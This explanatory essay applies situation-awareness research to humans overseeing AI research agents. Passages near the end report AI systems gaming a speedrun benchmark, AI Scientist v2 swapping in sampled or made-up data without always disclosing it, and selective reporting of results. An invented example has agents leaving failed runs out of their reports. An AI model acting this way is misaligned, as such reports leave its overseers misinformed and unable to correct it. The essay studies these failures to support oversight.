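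A month-long project still has short deadlines. The same screen can show milestones for the next 24, 48 or 72 hours alongside the time the water around the fuel would take to boil if cooling failed, a standard measure of how long staff would have to respond. St. Germain and Hugo write that most outage activities need monitoring in real time or close to it. Outage managers therefore need to look ahead over several short periods at once, and an outage can't be classed simply as slow or fast work.

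This is the most developed attempt so far to give people situation awareness of something that lasts for weeks. The project team had tried the prototype themselves with schedule data from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and discussed it with staff there and at other utilities. When they wrote the report, they hadn't tested it in a real outage or put it through a full usability evaluation. They had used the theory to help decide what to put on the screen, but they had no evidence yet that the screen made anyone more aware.

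### Do the levels explain mistakes or just name them?

*Human Performance Improvement Tools and Situation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Outage* (Solberg and Kwei-Narh, 2023) applies the theory to outage workers more directly, matching 12 routines for preventing mistakes to the three levels. Marking each completed step in a procedure helps people at Level 1 by making them less likely to lose their place after an interruption. A briefing before the job helps at Level 2 by giving people a better mental model of it. Pausing to think through what an action will do helps at Level 3.

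Matching routines to levels involves some judgment. In three-way communication, one worker gives a message, another repeats it in their own words, and the first confirms it. Solberg and Kwei-Narh put this under Level 2 because its main purpose is to make sure the listener understands, though it could also prevent mishearing, a Level 1 error. Two of the 12 routines appear under more than one level.

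Their most interesting point concerns a "questioning attitude", the habit of looking for gaps and inconsistencies. They count it partly as a Level 1 (perception) tool because it helps workers notice things. But a worker can't notice that a step is missing from a procedure without already understanding the job, so perception here depends on comprehension. Similarly, a supervisor would need to understand the research to notice that the agents never ran an obvious control experiment.

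Solberg and Kwei-Narh say their account still needs testing, and they suggest a test. If briefings work by improving mental models, people who attend one should be able to draw a richer map of what causes what in the job, and teams with richer maps should work more safely. The prediction could fail if briefings don't produce richer maps, or if teams with richer maps don't work more safely.

Solberg, Nystad and McDonald (2022), in *Situation awareness in outage work*, had already studied events during outages at US nuclear plants between 2016 and 2020. Solberg and Kwei-Narh cite that work when they say that outage conditions make situation awareness errors more likely. Real events are better evidence than a diagram, but records of them leave out how often workers had the same lapse and nothing went wrong, so they can't show by themselves how much poor awareness raises the risk.

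In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly that researchers often treat ideas like situation awareness as causes without explaining how they produce their effects. For example, "He missed the valve because he lost situation awareness" may only mean that he missed the valve. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Process Overview, because its designers measured awareness separately from the rest of performance, but it still applies to the outage work.

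Everyone also knows what "finished" means for an outage, which is a great advantage over research. On day 21, the invented program will have completed 840 of its 1,680 experiments. Its progress curve will look perfect whether the agents have found an excellent training method or spent three weeks on a bug.

### Slow work without a plan

Disease surveillance has no finish date, and the situation it tracks can develop over weeks or months. Even perception is slow. People fall ill, some see a doctor, and a few get tested before reports reach a health agency, so the figures an official sees this morning reflect infections from days or weeks earlier.

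Comprehension depends on knowing the normal state, which statisticians have to estimate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention long compared the share of deaths due to pneumonia and influenza with a seasonal baseline from earlier years. The agency set its epidemic threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline, a level that ordinary random variation would exceed in about 5% of weeks. This works for influenza because it comes back every winter. In January 2020 nobody had a baseline for COVID-19, and officials had to work out what normal spread looked like as the disease spread. Research programs usually lack a baseline too, and have to work out what is normal as they go.

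In public health, "situational awareness" has often meant a computer network. A 2006 US law required the federal health department to build a national network that delivered data in nearly real time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2017 that the department had made little progress. A finished network would have brought officials data sooner, but it would not have ensured that they understood it. A research organization could make the same mistake by giving its supervisors a live feed of every experiment and assuming that they therefore understand the work.

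Operating a Mars rover is closer to research because the operators are trying to learn something. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. For much of the Spirit and Opportunity missions, which began in 2004, the team sent a day's commands, waited, and studied what came back before planning the next day. The three levels of situation awareness are easy to apply here: what the images and instruments show, what that means for the rover and for the geology, and where the rover will be tomorrow.

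In April 2005 Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft sand. Its wheels kept turning long after it had stopped making progress, and the team on Earth found out only when the data arrived. They took about five weeks to get the rover out. Because they couldn't watch it more closely, they then had it compare camera images during risky drives to check that it was moving, and stop if it was slipping too much. The agents in the invented program could run a similar check by repeating an old experiment every day to see whether it still gives the same result.

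The best-known studies of these rover teams are ethnographies, in which a researcher joins a group and observes how it works. William Clancey's *Working on Mars* (2012) and Janet Vertesi's *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) describe how scientists kept track of an inquiry for years, using meetings, maps and repeatedly reprocessed images to build a shared sense of a place they would never visit. But the studies weren't designed to test Endsley's three levels, and they don't measure whether a scientist with better awareness made better decisions. The rovers also differed from AI research agents in that they mostly did what the team had planned that day, while the agents choose their own next experiments.

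### No study of a research program

Researchers have applied situation awareness to many jobs, but rarely to scientific research. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identified 2,860 empirical studies published up to April 2024. Driving (600), healthcare (572) and aviation (428) account for 56% of them. Scientific research is not among the review's 11 main fields, or among the four smaller areas, with fewer than 20 papers each, grouped as "others": oil mining, plant management, construction safety and equipment installation.

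The review could have missed relevant studies. Fang and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed articles in English that used the phrase "situation awareness", so they would not have found a study of how laboratory heads keep up with their teams if it used different words. They also excluded 173 papers that didn't apply the concept to a specific field. Still, a substantial body of work on research programs would probably have appeared in the list.

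Nobody in these fields seems to have tested what people responsible for a research program knew about it over several weeks and checked whether those who knew more made better decisions. The nearest experiments measured awareness over minutes in a simulator. The work that lasted weeks produced a dashboard, a classification and some very good descriptions. In nearly every case, people had a normal state, a schedule or a daily plan to compare events with.

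## Which causes of lost awareness would carry over to slow work?

Endsley also classified the ways people lose track of a situation. Some happen only when people are rushed, but others could affect someone with plenty of time.

Endsley's taxonomy of situation awareness errors sorts the causes by level. Forgetting a fact counts as a perception error, even if the person took it in at first. The examples in this table are invented.

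| Level | Cause | Example from the invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The data weren't available | The agents didn't record which runs crashed |
| Perception | The data were hard to detect | The crash count is in a footnote on page 30 |
| Perception | The person didn't look | The supervisor skips the failed runs |
| Perception | The person misread the data | The supervisor reads 0.6% as 6% |
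| Perception | The person forgot | The supervisor forgets that a key result came from a single run |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | The supervisor doesn't know the new method well enough to see that a result is odd |
| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | The supervisor treats the new method as a variant of an old one |
| Comprehension | Too much reliance on defaults | The supervisor assumes the agents used the usual test data |
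| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The supervisor can't say what will happen on a larger model |
| Projection | Extending a trend too far | The supervisor expects last week's gains to continue |

### Errors in cockpits and hospitals

In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from American pilots and controllers. About 76% of the errors were at the level of perception. The most common cause, at 35% of all errors, was that the person didn't attend to available information. Forgetting accounted for 8.4%, and faulty use of mental models for about 18%.

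Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, applied the same scheme to reports from German hospitals. For each incident, two experts identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug, then judged whether poor awareness had led to it and at which level. They found an awareness error in 163 of the 200 incidents.

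| Level | Share of aviation errors | Share of hospital errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76% | 47% |
| Comprehension | 20% | 39% |
| Projection | 3% | 15% |

(As shares of all 200 hospital incidents, the figures are 38.0%, 31.5% and 12.0%.)

The mix of causes differs a lot even between flying and anesthesia, which both involve watching live displays. Schulz and colleagues suggest that training and staffing are less standardized in hospitals than in airlines. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anesthetist has to decide which information to get. For example, a line into an artery gives a continuous blood pressure reading, but inserting it carries some risk. A research supervisor is more like the anesthetist, because many facts about the program don't exist until someone uses computing power to run an experiment.

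This also makes the levels harder to tell apart. If the anesthetist has no arterial line, the missing reading could count as a failure of perception, or the decision to do without it could count as a failure of comprehension. The two experts initially agreed on the level in only 67% of cases. Their kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one error led to another, they recorded only the more basic one, which inflates the share of errors attributed to perception.

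These figures are shares of the errors that people reported after something had gone wrong. They are not error rates, because nobody counted how often a pilot read the altimeter correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews read their displays 10,000 times and made 100 forecasts, and that 76 readings and 3 forecasts were wrong. The error rate would be 0.76% for reading and 3% for forecasting, so forecasting would be about four times as error-prone despite producing far fewer errors.

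Voluntary reporting skews the data further. Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that hospital staff are less likely to report emergencies, or severe complications that could end in a lawsuit. Perception errors may also be easier to report than the others, because a doctor can write that nobody heard the beeper but has little to describe when nobody thought to make a forecast.

### Which causes need a hurry?

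Forgetting within seconds causes lost awareness only under time pressure, because a person with time to spare can write things down. Slower forgetting also affects a supervisor, but notes help with that too. Misreading a number is in principle less dangerous when the supervisor can read it again. But in the invented program, the supervisor has under two minutes per result even when reviewing all day, so many numbers will get only one look.

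Failing to attend to information, the most common cause in aviation, depends on how much there is to look at. A pilot neglects one gauge because they are watching another. A supervisor might neglect 200 results because the other 80 looked more interesting, or because the agents left them out of their summary. Both are the same error in Endsley's scheme, but the remedies differ. A warning sound might alert the pilot, while the supervisor might do better to open a few of the neglected results at random.

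Missing data could easily be a bigger problem in research than in flying. Engineers decide what an altimeter measures long before takeoff, but agents that write their own experiments also decide what to record in each run.

The comprehension errors don't require haste, and some of the hospital cases developed fairly slowly. One patient was receiving ropivacaine, a local anesthetic, through an epidural, a thin tube near the spinal cord. Staff stopped the infusion on the third day after surgery. The anesthetist was too busy to visit the next morning and discovered that evening that someone had restarted the drug and connected it to a vein. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to a wrong mental model. The missed visit lengthened the time between reviews, and the mistake went uncorrected until the anesthetist returned.

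In another case, a nurse prepared ketamine at 50 milligrams per milliliter, the usual concentration for sedation. The patient's order, which the nurse could have checked, was for 1 milligram per milliliter. A colleague noticed the error at the change of shift. By then the patient had a headache but was awake and seemed otherwise all right. A supervisor who assumes that the agents used the standard settings could make the same mistake and take much longer to discover it.

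Projection errors can also occur without time pressure. Anyone can extend a trend too far, and having a week to think doesn't give researchers a mental model of something nobody has tried.

Schulz and colleagues also compared routine cases with emergencies and found no difference in the levels at which errors occurred. This suggests that haste doesn't determine which errors people make, but the evidence is weak. Only about 42 of the 200 cases were emergencies, too few to reveal anything but a large difference, and even routine anesthesia can go wrong in minutes.

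Research supervisors might make relatively fewer perception errors than pilots and relatively more errors of comprehension and projection, but this inference is untested and could easily be wrong. A supervisor with 280 results to review can overlook a great deal, so the share of perception errors might even be higher. Testing the inference would require collecting cases in which research programs went astray and classifying them in the same way.

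### Why false pictures last

A wrong picture of the situation is hardest to correct when it also determines how the person interprets the evidence against it, which researchers call a *representational error*. In an experiment Jones reported in 1997, air traffic controllers worked in a realistic simulation with a false picture of the traffic, and Jones introduced cues that contradicted it. Only 35% of the cues led the controllers to realize that their picture was wrong.

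Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, which looks like the journal version of the same work, compared several kinds of cue. To illustrate them, imagine a controller who wrongly believes that a flight is about to land nearby:

- *Bizarre* information clashes with the picture so badly that it seems absurd, as when the pilot asks to climb.
- *Irrelevant* information has no bearing on the picture, such as a remark about a faulty cabin light.
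- *Unexpected* information is something the picture gave no reason to expect, such as a question about the weather in a distant city.
- An *expected event* can also fail to happen. The pilot never asks to descend.

Jones and Endsley predicted that bizarre information would affect awareness more than irrelevant information, and it did. They also predicted that unexpected events would affect it more than the absence of expected ones, but the results didn't support this. Jones had reported in 1997 that the absence of expected events exposed the false picture most often, 56% of the time.

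This is a little surprising, because people are usually bad at noticing what isn't there. Controllers may do well at it because their work is full of events that should happen at a known time and place, which makes a missing one easy to notice. A weekly report from AI agents lists what they did, so the supervisor would notice a missing result only if they already had a definite expectation of it, preferably in writing.

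The 35% applies to a single cue, and a person with a false picture usually encounters more than one. If each cue independently had a 35% chance of exposing the false picture, at least one of three cues would do so about 73% of the time. But the cues are unlikely to be independent, because a person who has found a reason to dismiss the first can use the same reason to dismiss the second.

Dismissing evidence in this way, or *explaining it away*, is a particular danger in research because the excuses are often correct. Experiments do fail because of bugs, bad settings and bad luck, so a supervisor who abandoned a promising method at the first contrary result would also be making a mistake.

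The trouble starts when someone judges each excuse separately. Suppose the agents take it for granted that a certain method helps, and 20 of the week's experiments test this in one way or another. Suppose also that bugs reverse the result of one experiment in ten. If the method does help, about two of the 20 will seem to show that it doesn't, and a supervisor who blames bugs for those two will be right. If six contradict it, a bug is still a reasonable explanation for any one of them, but six or more bugs would turn up in only about 1% of such weeks. (This assumes that the bugs are independent. A single bug in shared code could spoil all six, and the supervisor would want to know about that as well.)

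More time lets a supervisor do this sum, but it also lets them think of better excuses for dismissing contrary results. The agents may supply these excuses themselves. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people tend to start from an AI system's assessment and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, which encourages them to confirm it. If an agent reports a contrary result and adds "probably a bug", the supervisor starts from that excuse.

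A controller with a false picture of the traffic also tends to discover the error fairly soon, because the aircraft don't move as expected. In a research program, a similar error may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Out of the loop

In the *out-of-the-loop problem*, people lose track of a task once a machine does it for them, and then struggle to take over when the machine fails. This happens often. In one of Endsley's early experiments, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that follows rules drawn from human expertise. When the system failed, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People under full automation had taken in the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant, most likely because they had watched a machine work things out instead of doing it themselves.

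In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes a general pattern she calls the *automation conundrum*. As people automate more of a system and make the automation more reliable, its overseers know less about what is happening and are less able to take over.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. It also cites failures in power grids and oil drilling. Like the incident reports, these cases show that the problem occurs but not how often, and they exclude accidents that automation prevented.

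The experimental evidence for the "conundrum" is mixed. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, 11 of which measured situation awareness. With more automation, awareness tended to fall in five of those 11, rise in two and show no trend in four. Both experiments in which it rose were Endsley's own work with David Kaber. In the earlier one, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task, and their awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options. However, they recovered worse from failures when the computer had also been carrying out the actions.

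In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students, mostly on laboratory tasks. They found little sign of the pattern in the other four. In their own experiment, unpublished at the time, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator, and their awareness improved substantially as the researchers automated more of the procedures. But Jamieson and Skraaning gave no result for how well the operators took over after a failure, which is half of what the conundrum predicts.

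This seriously challenges the idea that the conundrum is a law. A licensed operator knows the plant thoroughly and may use the time that automation frees to understand it better. A research supervisor is an expert too, but can't know the program's findings in advance, which seems a good reason to expect the supervisor to do worse than the operators did. In the meta-analysis, harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information and began choosing actions. The agents in the invented program choose every experiment, which also suggests the supervisor would do worse.

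### Does it matter if nobody has to take over quickly?

The conundrum combines a claim about knowing what is going on with a claim about taking control, and slow work weakens only the second. A supervisor can pause the agents, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in midair. If the supervisor took three days to work out what had gone wrong, the invented program would lose 120 experiments, about 7% of its total. That would be a substantial loss, but it wouldn't put anyone in danger.

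But the supervisor has to realize that something is wrong before pausing the agents. An autopilot normally sounds an alarm when it disconnects. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, produced an excellent score, and the trouble appeared only when the method went into production. A supervisor who is out of the loop may therefore never react, even with plenty of time to do so.

Endsley attributes lost awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement. Lapses of vigilance, or failures to keep watching for something rare, are the least likely of these to affect a weekly review. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and they began to miss more of the jumps within about half an hour. A supervisor who reads a report once a week doesn't have to watch continuously.

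*Complacency*, or checking too little because the machine is usually right, can occur without continuous watching. Suppose one weekly summary in 20 is seriously misleading. About 74% of supervisors (0.95^6) would never see a misleading one among the program's six, and after five good reports it would be natural to skim the sixth. If the agents improved to one misleading summary in 100, 94% of supervisors would never see one, and they would have even less reason to check.

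The loss of engagement probably carries over best. Someone who designs an experiment has to think about what each outcome would mean, a step that someone who only reads the result can skip. Psychologists have also known since the 1970s that people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. A supervisor could recover some of this engagement by working through a few results from the raw data before reading the agents' interpretation, though that takes up time the agents were supposed to save.

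People are poor judges of their own awareness, so they can't reliably make up for these losses by looking harder when they feel out of touch. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness barely matched objective measures of it. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which some 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% said it had made them more complacent.

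## Why do people misjudge slow processes even when they have time to think?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have put people in charge of simulated systems that respond slowly, and most people control them badly. This is surprising, because a slow process gives people more time to reread the numbers, sleep on them and ask a colleague. Some of these experiments rushed the participants, so the ones that didn't are the better guide to how a supervisor with time to think would perform.

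### Three kinds of delay

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who ran many of the early experiments, pointed out in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (1989) that the effects of an action in some industrial processes may not show for hours. *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, by Brehmer and Elg, divides such delays into three kinds. *Dead time* is the time before the system starts to respond. A *time constant* is the time an action needs to take effect. An *information delay* is the time between the effect and when the decision maker learns of it.

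All three delays feel the same to the person waiting. Suppose the supervisor of the invented program tells the agents to try a new approach. They may first have to finish the experiments already in their queue (dead time). The approach may then need days of tuning before it beats the old one (time constant), and the good result sits in a log until the next review (information delay). If reviews are weekly and results arrive evenly, this last delay averages three and a half days. Daily reviews would cut it to half a day, but they wouldn't shorten the other two, and they would give the supervisor more chances to step in too early.

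In Brehmer's best-known simulation, a student plays a fire chief who sends units across a map while a forest fire spreads. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder report that people in earlier studies coped with travel time by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. To test whether people had really learned the travel times, they had ten students fight 28 fires each. One unit could put out a nearby fire, but a distant fire would need four by the time the units arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones.

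The students had also spread their units around the forest before each fire started. In a second experiment, 40 students had to keep their units still until a fire broke out, and they no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire. They lost their base in 11% of runs, compared with 0.7% in the first experiment. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how fast the simulation ran, so the ban on moving early may not explain the whole gap. The more successful students sent more units at once to both kinds of fire.

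So people worked around the delay without learning how long it was. But the fires burned in real time, with a new picture every 10 or 20 seconds. The students might have done better with an afternoon to plan.

### Ordering the same dinner twice

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987; journal version 1989) studied delay with a board game about selling beer. Four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much beer to order or brew. That beer arrives some weeks later. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case on backorder costs $1. Customers order four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there. Only the retailer sees this demand directly.

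The 44 players, students and executives, ran up costs averaging ten times those of a simple computer strategy with the same information. They ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and later had far too much. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never wanted more than eight. Sterman used only 11 of about 48 games, mostly because players in the others had made bookkeeping errors, and he thought this slightly biased the sample toward better players.

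His explanation starts with a diner who orders a meal whenever the waiter passes and the diner is still hungry. By the time the first plate arrives, several more are on the way. Sterman found that a similar rule described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × beer on order)

*a* is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player who counts all the beer on order has a *b* of 1, but the average *b* was 0.34.

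One factory player had an *a* of 0.65 and a *b* of 0. Suppose this player is 30 cases short and new beer takes three weeks to arrive. The player orders about 20 extra cases. A week later the shortage looks the same, so the player orders another 20, and 20 more the week after. About 60 cases arrive to fill a gap of 30. In the real game, this player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock.

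Afterward, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew demand rising steeply and then falling, and blamed the customers for their losses. The players had caused these swings themselves but mistook them for changes in the outside world. Someone who makes this mistake will look for better forecasts of demand when the problem is how they place orders.

Time pressure doesn't explain these errors. Players of the beer game had to decide quickly, but in an earlier game of Sterman's, each player managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. They also failed to account for investments they had already started.

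Uncertainty about demand isn't the whole explanation either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player in a similar game how likely each level of demand was, but orders still varied more the further up the supply chain they went.

The same impatience could make a research supervisor abandon a good idea. Suppose a new approach in the invented program needs 300 experiments before its advantage shows. The agents run 280 between reviews, so at the next review the approach will still look worse than the old one. A supervisor who switched direction at every review could abandon one promising approach after another before any had time to work, and the records would make them all look like failures.

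Several agents could also overreact together. Sterman doubted that individual managers forget what they have on order. He thought the trouble in real markets was that many competitors order without knowing about each other's orders. If five agents notice the same fault and each corrects for it separately, the combined correction may be far too strong even though every agent acted sensibly.

### Confusing the rate with the total

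The second mistake can happen without any delay. Some quantities build up, such as water in a bathtub, and the total depends on everything that has flowed in and out:

total now = total at the start + everything added − everything removed

A total keeps rising as long as more comes in than goes out, even if the inflow is shrinking. People often expect it to fall as soon as the inflow does. *Learning How Accumulation Works* gives the example of officials who underestimated how long Beijing's air pollution would take to clear before the 2008 Olympics.

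In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute over half an hour. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). Only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were.

The store is fullest in minute 13, when the two lines cross, because after that more people leave than enter. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when arrivals exceed departures by the most. The store is filling fastest then, but it keeps filling for another five minutes.

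The researchers then tried to prevent the mistake. Students did no better with tables or written descriptions than with graphs, and replacing the store with a bathtub didn't help either. The researchers also gave some students up to an hour and let them leave as soon as every answer was right. On the first try, only 16% and 13% of these students correctly answered the two questions about the total. They could try again after learning which answers were wrong, and by the end of the hour 81% and 84% had answered correctly.

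Even a constant flow confused some people. If ten people enter an empty store each minute and five leave, the store holds 5 people after one minute, 10 after two, and so on up to 25 after five. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got this wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5 for every minute.

People with technical training do better, though not reliably. When 282 MIT students sketched the number of people in a store over time, 83% got the easiest pattern right and 19% got the hardest right. About 71% of the wrong sketches copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

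In 2013 Raimo Hämäläinen and colleagues disputed the idea that people can't reason about accumulated totals. They argued that the department store task leads people to the wrong answer by drawing attention to the flows, and they got better answers by presenting it differently. Their objection is fair, but a research supervisor could still make the same mistake, because a weekly report that lists what happened that week also draws attention to the flows.

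### Thirty unchecked assumptions

A research program can accumulate untested assumptions. For example, an agent may assume that two datasets don't overlap, or that a setting that worked on one model will work on another. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Week | New assumptions | Assumptions checked | Change | Total unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 | +10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | +8 | 18 |
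| 3 | 10 | 4 | +6 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 28 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 30 |

Each weekly report looks at least as good as the one before. The agents make fewer new assumptions every week and keep checking old ones at the same rate, but the number of unchecked assumptions triples. Even if they made no more assumptions after week 6, checking the remaining 30 would take another seven and a half weeks, longer than the whole program.

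Suppose each unchecked assumption has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and the main result depends on all of them. The chance that at least one is wrong rises from 18% in week 1 to 45% in week 6 (1 − 0.98^30). Meanwhile, the training method may be getting faster every week, so the supervisor has no obvious reason to worry.

This is an analogy, and so is the case of the supervisor who keeps switching direction. Beer and shoppers follow fixed rules, whereas in research one well-chosen experiment might settle 20 assumptions at once, or show that none of them matters. The beer players also knew that their orders would arrive eventually. A supervisor waiting for a new approach to work doesn't know whether the benefit is late or will never come, and may wait weeks for nothing. A supervisor could also have a wrong mental model of the research, which tracking delays and totals carefully wouldn't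 fix.

### What a slow pace makes possible

Supervisors of slow work don't have to rely on intuition. They can keep notes, talk to colleagues, run the statistics and repeat an experiment, while most people in these studies worked alone for an hour or two. None of the experiments shows what a trained researcher would do if given a week and a spreadsheet.

The evidence on these aids is mixed. Players in the beer game each kept a sheet recording their stock and every order they had placed, but on average they still took only about a third of the beer on order into account. They had to work out for themselves how much was still on the way. A running total of beer on order might have helped more, but Sterman didn't test one.

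In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue let players see the stock levels along the whole chain. This helped a little. Orders swung less, but players still gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

*Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* (Funke, 1995) reviews several other aids. In one study, pairs controlled a simulated business better than individuals did. In another, groups of three did no better than individuals and learned less about how the system worked. A diagram of the system improved results in one experiment. In a second, it made no difference at first, but people who had seen it did better on a modified version of the task later.

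Practice seems to help, at least when people get a lot of it. Funke describes an experiment in which people controlled a simulated temperature for 1,200 cycles. Longer delays made their control worse, and warning them about the delay didn't help, but even people with the longest delay eventually learned to control the system. The supervisor of the invented program gets only six reviews, and nobody tells them whether their judgments were right.

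The most promising remedy may be to change the task so that it relies less on intuition, as the fire chiefs did when they moved their units early. Software can count unchecked assumptions without making the students' mistake, but only if the agents notice and record each one.

To allow for delays, the supervisor could decide in advance how many experiments a new approach will get before anyone judges it. Sterman found some support for sticking to a rule. When he replaced the beer game players with a computer following the rule that best described their own orders, costs fell by about 5% because the computer was more consistent. The saving was small because the rule reproduced the players' neglect of beer they had ordered but not yet received.

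Unlike the beer players, a research supervisor can also run the old and new approaches side by side. This would help show whether a change in the results came from the new approach or from something that affected both. But if the agents split their 40 daily experiments equally, the new approach would need 15 days to reach 300 experiments instead of seven and a half, and the supervisor would have to leave it alone through two disappointing reviews.

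## What would it mean to perceive and comprehend a research program?

To decide whether an approach deserves more time, a supervisor needs to know what the agents have done (perception, in Endsley's terms) and what their results mean as a whole (comprehension).

In a research program, *perception* (Level 1) means knowing which experiments the agents ran, which failed, which they dropped or repeated, and which data, baselines and metrics they used. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and a metric is a measure of success, such as accuracy or training time. *Comprehension* (Level 2) means knowing what the results together support, which explanations they rule out and why the research changed direction. The examples in this table are invented.

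| Perception: what happened | Comprehension: what it means |
|---|---|
| The agents tuned method A for a week and never tuned the baseline | Method A's lead may come from the tuning |
| The agents dropped method B after one run on a small dataset | Method B might still work |
| Two experiments disagree, and they used different test data | Both results could be right |

The supervisor can look up everything in the left-hand column if the agents recorded it. The right-hand column takes judgment. The agents can offer their own interpretation, but the supervisor then has to judge whether it is right.

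A contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible shows how someone could easily have the first level, perception, without the second, comprehension. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both improved on the solution they started from, which had once held the record. Most of the improvement came from training for less time. The old solution made 10.5 passes through the data, which was more than it needed, and every run by either model cut this to between 9 and 9.75, a reduction of 7% to 14%. Someone who knew only the scores might think the models had found a better method. That mistake wouldn't matter much to someone who just wants this classifier to train faster, but it would matter to someone looking for an idea to use elsewhere.

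### Week three

In week three of the invented program, the agents' report opens with a variant of method C that trains the model faster than anything before it. The supervisor reads the whole report and can recite every headline score. But the agents tried 31 variants of method C, and the report leaves out the 30 that failed.

Suppose that method C is useless, and that each variant has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one lucky success among the 31 variants the agents tried is then 1 − 0.95^31, or about 80%. On average, luck would produce about one and a half successes, so one success in 31 is roughly what a useless method would give.

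In Endsley's taxonomy this is a perception error, because the data never reached the supervisor. It also impairs comprehension, since the supervisor now thinks method C works. The supervisor therefore lets the agents build on it in week four, which uses another 280 experiments, a sixth of the program.

After learning about the 30 failures, the supervisor would still have to find out how the variants failed and work out what explains the results. If a single bug crashed all 30, the failures provide no evidence about method C. If the agents began with rough settings and improved them until the 31st attempt worked, the success may well be real. If the winner was also the only variant trained on cleaner data, the data may explain its success.

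Two checks would take little effort. The agents could run the winner again with fresh random numbers, and if it had only been lucky, it would have a 5% chance of succeeding a second time. The supervisor could also count the experiments in the report. The agents finished 280 that week, so a report that accounts for 250 is missing 30.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of problem in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two "AI scientist" systems that carry a study from a hypothesis to a written paper. They invented a task the systems couldn't have seen in training, sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, and used it to test for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage (letting test data influence training), misusing metrics, and reporting selectively.

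Neither system peeked at the test data, and neither seemed to pick metrics to make its results look better. But their choices were often arbitrary. Given a list of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four, regardless of how the list was ordered.

To test for leakage, the researchers had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no sound method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the full dataset with a small sample or with data it had made up, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reader would have to know about the flipped labels to see that 100% was impossible rather than just very good.

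To test for selective reporting, the researchers took five versions of a project and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that chose properly, without looking at the test scores, would have picked the same version as before. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the version with the worst training results, but after the reversal it did so 49% of the time. Choosing by test score has the same effect as the missing failures in week three, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

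Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch the flaws. For each flaw, they gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Caught poor choice of benchmarks | 67% | 87% |
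| Caught data leakage | 47% | 83% |
| Caught metric misuse | 42% | 76% |
| Caught selective reporting | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms on sound projects | 44% | 30% |

Selective reporting was the hardest flaw to catch, with or without the logs, probably because a paper contains no sign of the experiments it omits.

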